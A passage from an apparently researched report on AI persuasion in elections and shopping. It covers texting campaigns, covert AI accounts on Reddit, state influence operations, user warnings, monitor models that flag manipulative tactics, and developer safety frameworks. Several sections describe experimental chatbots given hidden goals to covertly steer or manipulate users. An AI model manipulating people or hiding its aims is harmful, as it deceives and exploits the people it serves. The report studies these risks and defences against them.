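Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, gave NPR a much higher figure. He said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if it doesn't count replies like "stop" as conversations. The reports also define engagement differently, and two people can exchange ten texts in a few minutes.

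Telephone agents have also struggled to get people to listen. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes calls made for the candidate Matt Diemer by an agent that introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer". Civox, the company behind the calls, said that fewer than 10% of people pick up robocalls, whether the voice is human or artificial. Most people hung up on Diemer's agent within seconds.

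Reply rates could fall further as more campaigns adopt the technology. A woman in Cleveland told NPR she gets up to five political texts a day and can't tell who sends them. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Still, a text can have an effect without a reply. Ordinary political texts raise turnout slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

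### How many minds a million texts might change

Combining these reply rates with the experimental results gives an estimate of what a texting campaign might achieve. Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and 10% to 20% of those have a real conversation, for a total of 1,700 to 3,400 conversations. If each has the same effect as the open conversation about basic income, the number of supporters would rise by 21 for every 100 conversations, or by about 360 to 710. In the British experiments, about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months. If the same share lasted here, the increase would then be roughly 50 to 100 supporters.

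Counting only long conversations may be too strict, because someone who sends two messages might also change their mind. If the conversation has its full effect on all 17,000 people who reply, about 3,600 change their minds at first, and a little over 500 of those changes last.

The result is a rough guide to scale, not a forecast, because its inputs come from very different settings. The reply rate is from one American campaign, the 21 points from paid participants discussing a policy on which few people have firm views, and the 15% from British participants discussing other policies. It is also uncertain who answers a campaign's texts, since they may already support the candidate or may reply only to complain.

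Its main use is to show where most of the potential effect is lost. The next table starts with 15% of people who reply having a real conversation, which gives about 80 lasting changes. It then raises one input at a time to its maximum.

| Input raised to its maximum | Starting value | Lasting changes per million texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 |
| Everyone replies | 1.7% | 4,700 |
| Everyone who replies has a real conversation | 15% | 540 |
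| The whole effect lasts | 15% | 540 |
| Everyone who has a real conversation changes their mind | 21% | 380 |

The reply rate matters most by far. Getting everyone to reply would produce almost 60 times as many lasting changes, while persuading everyone the agent talked to would produce fewer than five times as many. No campaign could get everyone to reply, but the calculation supports the sceptics' argument that attention limits AI persuasion more than skill does, at least when the agent has to contact strangers.

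Timing is much easier for a campaign to control. Sending its texts in the last few days before the election would raise the 50 to 100 changes to several hundred. The race matters too. When American voters talked with an AI about Harris or Trump, support for the AI's candidate rose by only about 2 points. Using 2 points instead of 21 reduces the 80 lasting changes to about 8.

### Looking for AI persuasion in election results

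Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked well, it should have shown up in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

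This tells us very little about chat agents, because viewers can't ask an AI-generated advertisement questions. Democrats and liberal groups, including Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia and the group that backed Taylor in Wisconsin, also used texting agents, so it isn't clear which party the agents should have helped. Some other campaign uses of AI never reach voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans polling simulated voters to see how real ones might react to an advertisement.

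Polling error is also a poor measure of persuasion, even for the advertisements. Polls can be wrong because some kinds of voters don't answer them or because turnout is unexpected. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans a point, the polls might have missed by five points without the advertisements. The last polls would also have included anyone the advertisements had already persuaded.

The effect of the texting agents would be far too small to see in the results. Even if they changed 500 minds among a million people, that would be only 0.05% of them, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. The results are evidence against AI having given Republicans a huge late advantage, but the reply rates already made such an advantage from texting agents very unlikely.

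### Covert accounts on public forums

An operator can avoid low reply rates by going where people already want to argue, as the Zurich researchers did with their covert accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They invented identities for these accounts, including a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch argues that the experiment's lack of ethics makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI for serious manipulation would lie too.

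This is the clearest case of covert AI persuasion working on people who hadn't signed up for a study. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users, but that rank doesn't measure how many people changed their minds or how many would have done so anyway.

AI also takes part openly in public arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that users bring chatbots into political debates. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle an argument intends to read its answer, and everyone else following the thread may read it too.

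State-backed influence operations seem to have had much less success finding an audience. OpenAI rates the operations it catches on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None of the five operations in its first report on the subject, in 2024, scored above the second level. Some had used AI to write replies to their own posts, and a few operators accidentally posted messages that revealed the text was AI-generated, as The Decoder reported.

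More recent operations haven't clearly done better. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in China who attacked the company and the building of American data centres. OpenAI found no sign that they had shifted public opinion or had much reach beyond their own activity. It gave the part it calls "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating, meaning it stayed on one platform and didn't spread.

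Influence operations can involve a lot of effort even when their reach is unknown. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit reports on a wider set of operations. OpenAI called those operations "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

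OpenAI's reports probably miss some of the most capable operators, because the company can study only the accounts it detects. A skilled operator may avoid detection or run an open model that no company monitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so no developer sees the whole operation. The Breakout Scale also measures how far content spreads rather than whether it persuades people. This suits mass posting better than private conversations, where an agent could persuade a few well-chosen people without anything spreading.

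### Voters who ask a chatbot for advice

A voter who asks a chatbot about an election has already given it her attention. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey that found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. It also reports that chatbots have given voters wrong information about voting and have recommended candidates.

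Political questions are still a small part of what people ask AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The last figure is very rough because it represents only about 25 conversations. The analysis covered a single week, over a month before the midterms, and people probably asked more political questions as election day approached.

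A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people, since a voter needs to ask only once to be counted. On the assistant built for the basic income experiment, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.7%) during the eight weeks were about the midterms. If each came from a different person, almost half of the 3,160 participants had one. A few enthusiasts probably had many of them, but the researchers didn't report how many people were involved.

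The total number also depends on how many people use a chatbot. If Americans had 100 million chatbot conversations in a week (an invented figure), then by Anthropic's percentages there would be 510,000 conversations about elections and 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation. The Wisconsin campaign received about 10,000 replies.

Velez and colleagues expect these voters to be hard to influence, because people who bring up politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and have settled views. That seems likely for someone who wants to argue about Trump, but less so for someone filling in her ballot who asks which of two unfamiliar judges to choose. She may have no existing opinion of either judge, and she can vote before the effect of the answer fades.

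Campaigns can try to influence these answers without running their own agent. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study which found that chatbots mostly cite news coverage, and that they are more likely to give a coherent account of a party's position when the party frames it the same way in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. The study advised campaigns to publish clearer material on each issue for chatbots to draw on. A campaign that does this can reach voters who would have deleted its texts, and those voters may not realise that it influenced the answer.

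## Whether people can resist AI persuasion

People seldom notice on their own that an AI is steering them, and they are bad at telling its false claims from its true ones. In political conversations, though, a few sentences warning people about the AI's possible motives cut its persuasive effect roughly in half. A label saying only that it was an AI made no difference.

Resisting AI persuasion can take three steps: noticing the attempt, discounting what the AI says, and not doing what its operator wants. A woman whose shopping assistant keeps bringing up one brand of mattress might notice the pattern, give its praise less weight and buy another brand. She can fail at any of these steps. She can also resist without noticing the attempt or discounting the praise, for example by never buying anything on the day she hears about it.

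### Noticing

The experiments with debaters and canvassers give the clearest evidence on whether listeners can sense falsehood. Participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and the researchers compared these ratings with automated fact-checks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the ratings and the share of the persuader's claims that were false, so that share accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings (0.05²). People's sense that they had learned a lot was also linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. A listener who checks only the claims that sound wrong will probably miss many of the false ones.

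A hidden goal is hard to spot too. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, some people's assistants slipped arguments about basic income into ordinary chats. On a five-point scale, these people rated the assistant only 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than people with the unmodified version did. The gap would be about that size if one user in eight raised their rating by a point and the rest noticed nothing. Four in ten never came across the subject, so they had nothing to notice. But all participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice even less.

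Most shoppers did not suspect the chatbot of bias, and they did only a little better when it promoted products openly. In the eBook experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 22.3% of people said they had noticed some bias when the chatbot was pushing sponsored books, compared with 14.6% when it was also hiding its aim. When the chatbot promoted books openly, 80% of the books named by those who noticed bias were sponsored.

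Manipulation seems even harder to notice when the subject is emotional. Sabour and colleagues asked for feedback on their manipulative agents. In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the agent had only a hidden goal, and 29% did when it also had a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, and more participants might have voiced a suspicion if asked.

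### Why noticing is often not enough

Open persuasion is easy to recognise but can still work. At the end of the eight-week experiment, one group rated an openly persuasive chat and another rated a chat about autumn. The persuasive chat scored 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and it moved participants' views about ten times as far as the covert remarks had.

Shopping experiments show the same gap. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In the eBook experiment, the researchers later told everyone which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had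 tried to persuade.

One reason for the gap is that people can know a persuader's motive without knowing whether its claims are true. Suppose an agent tells a homeowner that a new boiler will save her £200 a year, and she knows that the agent's operator earns a commission. The true saving might be £200 or £50. She has no other figure, so she may trim the estimate to £150 and buy the boiler anyway. To discount the claim properly, she would need to know how much the commission had distorted it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that a warning about a false claim can supply the correct fact, but there is no established response for someone who learns that an AI is manipulating them.

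To resist persuasion, people also need an earlier opinion or choice they can return to. A voter who distrusts an agent's argument can keep her opinion, but a shopper facing thousands of unfamiliar books has no earlier choice, so even a recommendation she distrusts may be her best guide.

### Labels and warnings

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it helps to tell people they are talking to an AI. They had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies on which earlier experiments had found strong persuasion. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. A third saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, its method and its orders to conceal its goal.

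Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing the rise by more than 3.7 points in either direction. When people also read the instructions, support rose by 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked with a chatbot, though they had not known its purpose. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one. A label may matter more where people can't tell whether they are talking to a chatbot, as on the sales calls where customers bought far less once the chatbot identified itself.

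The experiment didn't test the instructions separately, so it can't show which one put people off. It may have been the instruction to conceal the goal, an instruction few operators would publish voluntarily.

A warning can also describe language models in general rather than the particular conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before chatting with an AI, some participants read a short paragraph saying that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

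The warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. In the Grok experiment, also telling some people which side the model would argue had no clear additional effect. The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%, because some people with extreme views would have given milder answers the second time without any persuasion, and a warning wouldn't have prevented that. These shifts looked like persuasion because the models nearly always argued against the participant's starting view.

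Telling people that the chatbot was politically biased had a smaller effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three exchanges. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no message, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest version.

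| What people read | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An "AI-generated" label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |
| A warning that AI can have motives and present one side | Orchinik and Rand | Down by 48% |
| A claim that the AI favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down by 28% |
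| A warning about promoted books and a "Sponsored" label | *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | 61.2% to 55.5% chose a sponsored book (could be chance) |

The eBook result stands out because most shoppers followed the chatbot's recommendations even though they knew the motive behind them. They may have had no earlier opinion to defend, or seen little harm in a sponsored book. The political results may therefore be a poor guide to how well warnings protect shoppers.

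#### Arguing back

Warned participants mostly resisted by arguing. In the experiment on economic beliefs, people who saw the strongest warning about bias wrote and argued more, but they weren't clearly more dismissive. British participants who had read the chatbot's instructions reported disagreeing more in their minds and sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure (3.4 versus 3.0).

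This doesn't show that arguing with an agent is a good defence, because people who have already decided not to believe it may argue more. Each objection also gives the agent another chance to reply. These conversations were short, and a sales agent that can keep answering for an hour might eventually persuade someone who resisted for three exchanges.

### Practice before the conversation

Some researchers want to prepare people long before they encounter a persuader. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces this approach to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. In his theory, people exposed to a weakened argument learn to resist the full-strength version later. Modern versions often teach people about persuasive tactics instead of particular arguments, for example by showing how a message uses fear.

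This approach has a good record with misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that such training helped people judge what was reliable without making them distrust everything. But they cite five other studies in which people who learned to recognise emotional manipulation became no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

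*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a way to train people to resist AI persuaders. In a preregistered experiment (the researchers published their plan in advance), 274 Americans either watched a video on the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training. The players chose the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers and picked the reply that would earn the higher reward. Some of the examples showed how a model learns to use emotional appeals and personal details. Each participant then talked with an AI agent that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels.

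The exercise reduced the odds of going along with the agent by 42%. If half the people who watched the video had gone along with the agent, about 37% of the players would have. The confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 65% reduction, so the true benefit could be tiny. The agents also appeared only minutes after the exercise, so the study doesn't show whether the protection would still work against a scammer a month later.

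### A second AI that watches the first

A warning can also appear during the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to steer them with tactics such as flattery or a lopsided comparison of two hotels. A separate model monitored the conversation and made a cartoon dog bark when it detected a tactic. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30.

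| Protection | Share of steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and practice at writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings had a statistically significant effect. The briefings may well work too, but a 12-point gap is hard to confirm with 30 people per group. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot favoured the one with the worse rating and the higher price. Half the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings.

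The warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the group with dismissible warnings flagged about as few as the unprotected group. Perhaps they saw no need to flag messages that a warning had already marked. But they also rated the conversation as no more manipulative afterwards, so the interruption may have been enough to make them reconsider.

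The tool also flagged innocent messages. By the researchers' counts, participants who could dismiss the warnings each got about nine correct alerts and four on turns with no planned manipulation, so nearly a third of the alerts were probably false. People who used such a tool every day might learn to ignore it.

The largest reduction came from an interface called DISARM, which Smith and colleagues tested on 488 Americans. Participants asked a chatbot for advice, and it secretly pushed them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface marked each manipulative reply for these participants, who could click to see the tactic and the hidden goal behind it. They moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than people without these disclosures.

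That figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a real product could achieve, because DISARM got its information from the manipulative chatbot, which had to record its planned tactic before writing each reply. The interface then displayed that plan. When the researchers had a model judge the text alone, it agreed with human raters barely more often than chance. The two human raters agreed with each other only moderately.

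The barking dog's model did much better, matching the planned tactics on about 80% of turns. But some of those tactics were so blatant that a careful operator would avoid them. In one, the chatbot claimed to have memories or physical sensations, such as still remembering the smell of bread.

### The evidence for each habit

Advocates of individual defence recommend habits that people can keep without special software. Most of the evidence for these habits is indirect, because it comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

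| Habit | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to talk | Indirect | Whether people can do it under pressure |
| Leaving early | Indirect | How much of the effect has already happened |
| Delaying the decision | Indirect | Whether a day or a week is long enough |
| Checking elsewhere | Indirect | Whether people remember to check |
| Asking a second assistant | Direct, but for automatic warnings | Whether asking works as well |

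People can resist AI persuasion by refusing to listen, since an argument they never hear can't persuade them. The only doubt is whether they manage to refuse. Most people already ignore campaign texts, which takes no effort, but hanging up on a friendly voice that claims to be calling from the bank is much harder.

The AI that had to write briefly and slowly was less persuasive, which suggests that hearing less helps people resist. But it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, so a conversation may still have much of its effect on someone who leaves halfway through.

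**Delaying.** Most of the AI's effect on political views had faded after five to ten months, but few people can put off replacing a boiler for that long. In the eight-week experiment, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among people whose chats had given the assistant a chance to make them in the day before the survey, and 0.06 among those whose chats had done so in the week before. Much of the effect of a passing remark may therefore fade within days, though the effect of a long conversation may fade more slowly.

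**Checking elsewhere.** People can't tell by feel which claims are false, so they have good reason to check claims that sound right. In the Paris task, participants could look up both hotels' ratings, yet half the unprotected group chose the worse hotel. Checking also does little when an operator selects true facts to mislead people. For example, a voter who looked up the judge's four rulings for burglary defendants would find that all four were real.

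**Asking a second assistant.** The barking dog test directly tested a second AI, but that AI intervened without being asked. People have to suspect that they need the opposing case before they ask for it, and most people in these experiments suspected nothing.

### Who is left unprotected

Every warning in these experiments came from researchers. A fraudster won't announce his motives, so his targets would depend on a general warning they had read earlier or on software that monitors the conversation. Warnings may also become less effective with repetition, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution. Their participants paid close attention to the label (97.8% of those who saw it remembered it), but people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

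The participants also differ from the people who most need protection. In the DISARM experiment, only 14 of the 488 were over 65, and more than half used AI daily or almost daily. An isolated widower who has begun to rely on a companion app might react very differently to a notice that the companion is manipulating him, and might even defend it.

People who trust AI may be more vulnerable to manipulation. In the Paris experiment, those who trusted it more followed the chatbot more often (correlation 0.22) and reported less manipulation (−0.33), though the researchers measured trust only afterwards. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages but followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else. Flattery was especially effective, with participants following 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagging only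 4% of the flattering messages.

### The cost of refusing good persuasion

A defence that works against every persuader also works against honest ones. In the experiment on economic beliefs, for example, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and argued for the experts' view. The share of people who completely abandoned their mistaken belief was 34.4% without a message about bias and 22.1% with the strongest message.

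The message worked on both Democrats and Republicans, although the two groups received opposite claims about the same model. Politicians who want their supporters to ignore inconvenient facts could use the same method. Some already accuse AI of bias, including Donald Trump, who has often called it "woke".

Warnings could also make AI conversations less effective at reducing conspiracy beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced such beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If a general warning halved that effect, as it did for political opinions, the reduction would be about 0.23 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand haven't tested this, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Their warning didn't clearly reduce people's trust in AI in general, but someone who trusts AI as much as before can still dismiss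 a particular argument that would have corrected a mistake.

The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gives a rough idea of when people are better off ignoring an AI completely. Compared with working alone, listening to Claude raised people's share of correct answers by 19 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, people would be better off ignoring it only if it misled them on more than about 56% of the questions. A usually honest assistant misleads people far less often than that, but an unexpected caller asking for bank details probably does so much more often.

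The size of the possible loss matters as well as how common deception is. One fraud can cost more than years of good advice is worth, so it makes sense to refuse to send large payments to strangers even if most strangers are honest.

Ideally, training would make people more resistant to bad persuaders than to good ones. There is weak evidence that the role-playing exercise did this. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more on average to the charity than people who had watched the video ($72 against $62) and less to the agent with no stated cause ($43 against $61). The groups were small, so these differences could easily be due to chance. A smaller share of the players gave to the charity at all, so the exercise may have put off some Save the Children donors as well as protecting people from the other agent.

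## Whether developers, platforms and law can limit AI persuasion

An operator needs four things to profit from a persuasive agent: a model that argues well, a channel to the person, a listener who doesn't know what the agent is for, and a payoff such as a sale or a vote. A person's own caution mainly helps them recognize what the agent is for. Developers, platforms and lawmakers can act on all four, and blocking any one is enough to stop the operator from profiting.

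| What the operator needs | Measures that can take it away | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive model | Tests before release, usage bans, limits on how agents talk | Developers |
| A channel | Sender checks, consent rules, removal of fake accounts | Phone networks, platforms, regulators |
| An unsuspecting listener | Duties to disclose | Operators, under threat of penalties |
| A payoff | Fines, refunds, contracts that need later confirmation | Regulators, courts, banks |

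Imperfect measures can stop more attempts together than any one of them would alone. If one measure against each of the four needs stopped half of all attempts, and the measures failed independently, one attempt in 16 would succeed. In practice more would succeed, because the measures tend to fail together. For example, a criminal abroad who runs his own model escapes the developer's rules, ignores disclosure laws and is hard to sue.

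### How developers test for manipulation

In an unusually detailed test published by Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They assigned some participants to discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy conversations, another model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency.

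Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. Yet the two versions did not clearly differ in how many people they persuaded about policy. Training a model not to use fear and guilt might therefore leave it just as persuasive. Such training would still be worth doing, because trying to frighten someone into a decision is wrong even when it fails, but it wouldn't protect people from an AI that pursues a bad goal without those tactics.

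The results also varied by subject and country. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) notes that the AI was least effective on health. Results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one subject in one country holds for others. Repeating studies of this size for every release would be slow and expensive.

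Anthropic's election tests are cheaper because they involve no human participants. They measure whether Claude refuses to help with abuse, not how persuasive it is. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 properly and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that built step by step towards an influence operation, their scores fell to 94% and 90% respectively. Someone running such an operation can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded.

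Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a more restricted model, Mythos Preview, each completed more than half of the tasks. This second result roughly indicates what an operator could do with an equally capable model that had no safeguards.

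Outside the West, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also included persuasion and manipulation among the seven risks it assessed in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

### What the companies have committed to

Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. Under that framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards.

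OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three areas and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the framework also left persuasion off its list of areas for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or as part of its usage rules.

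OpenAI gave up the one rule under which a model's persuasiveness alone could have stopped its release. There is a reasonable case for the change, since any capable model can persuade and the harm depends mostly on who uses it and for what.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. A model that reaches it needs a formal safety argument before public release.

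| Company | Its own safety policy | Its document for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No persuasion category since April 2025 | Names harmful manipulation but sets no risk levels for it |
| Anthropic | No threshold for manipulation | Includes harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses |
| Google DeepMind | One exploratory threshold | No separate document compared here |

Regulation seems to have led Anthropic and OpenAI to cover manipulation, which their own policies left out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but the company includes manipulation only in its compliance framework, published in December 2025. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own policy and restored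 it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, which may be visible only across many accounts. But such monitoring misses open models that people run privately, and a company has little reason to report persuasion by its own assistant.

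These frameworks also concern very severe harm. OpenAI's definition includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A fraud that took $200 from each of a million pensioners would cost them $200 million, well below that figure. Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest protection against theft for a manipulative model, partly because it thinks "social defenses" are viable, though others would have to build them. The company may also consider whether rivals already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards, so one careless developer can lower the standard for the rest.

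OpenAI's policy may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. It was doing so because its models were getting better at hacking, so there's no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

### Bans on political campaigning

A usage ban can stop a campaign from using a particular company's model, however persuasive that model is. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Implied advocacy counts too, and violators can lose access to their accounts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lets campaigns use the company's tools for human-directed work such as planning, translation and everyday writing. An agent like the Wisconsin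 one that texted over a million voters would seem to break the ban if it ran on an OpenAI model.

Companies have different rules on political use, so an operator turned away by one can try another. Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns and fake content but considers writing campaign material legitimate. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Perplexity prohibited use for political campaigns, while xAI had no clear election policy.

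Enforcement has been inconsistent. Futurism reported that in 2023 OpenAI acted against a company that advertised its technology for political use. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But Mozilla Foundation researchers got ChatGPT to write personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription.

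The ban is hard to enforce because the model receives one request at a time. "Write a friendly text to a nurse about hospital funding" could come from a volunteer writing to one neighbour or from a program working through a list of 100,000 nurses. The company has to look at the volume of requests to tell them apart, and a careful operator can spread the requests across accounts. The ban also disadvantages honest candidates with little money, since a candidate with three volunteers may have no other way to answer voters' questions, while a well-funded campaign can hire people to do it.

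### Limits on how an agent talks

Developers or regulators could let agents argue but make them less persuasive. The most direct way is to limit the length and speed of their replies. An AI restricted to a human pace only matched the coached debaters it had previously beaten. Ordinary users would find such a limit very frustrating, because a 294-word answer delivered 51 words at a time, with a 92-second wait before each part, would take about nine minutes.

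The limit would make more sense if it applied only to agents that contact people on an operator's behalf. A homeowner comparing boilers could still get a full answer from her own assistant, while the manufacturer's agent would have to be brief. Even then, the limit would probably protect people's opinions better than their money, because the best methods of getting people to act need few words.

An accuracy requirement would leave people better informed but might not make agents much less persuasive, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive in the British experiments. An agent could still mislead people by carefully choosing which true facts to present. Honest users would get slower answers and more refusals, especially on local subjects where there is little to check answers against. For example, a voter asking about an obscure judge might get no answer.

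Limiting an assistant's memory does not seem worthwhile as a defence against more persuasive arguments. Personal information makes arguments only slightly more persuasive, and without memory every user would have to explain their job, illness or family again each time. The case is stronger for limiting what operators do with the records. A company could let its assistant remember that a woman is recently widowed, so that it doesn't ask after her husband, but forbid its sales department to use that fact to target her.

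The shopping experiments suggest that another limit could be to forbid an assistant to promote products whose sellers pay its operator. People chose far fewer sponsored books when the eBook chatbot described them neutrally. Shoppers would lose little from such a rule, but the operator would lose revenue and might charge for the assistant instead.

### Controlling the channel

Phone networks can check and block the senders of calls and texts. In the United States, phone companies digitally sign many calls to vouch that the caller has the right to use the number shown. Businesses and campaigns that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers also have to register with the carriers. These checks make impersonation harder, but they don't show whether the claims in a message are true. Recipients mostly can't see the checks either, which may be why the woman in Cleveland still couldn't tell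 who was texting her.

Consent rules are stronger for voices than for texts. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need a person's prior consent to use such a voice in a call to a mobile phone, and the consent must be in writing for sales calls. The rule also covers political campaigns, but they may make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

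People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Ten thousand calls could therefore cost an operator $5 million to $15 million, far more than the price of making them. That should deter any company with assets to lose. The ruling is now less secure because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts needn't follow the commission's reading of the law.

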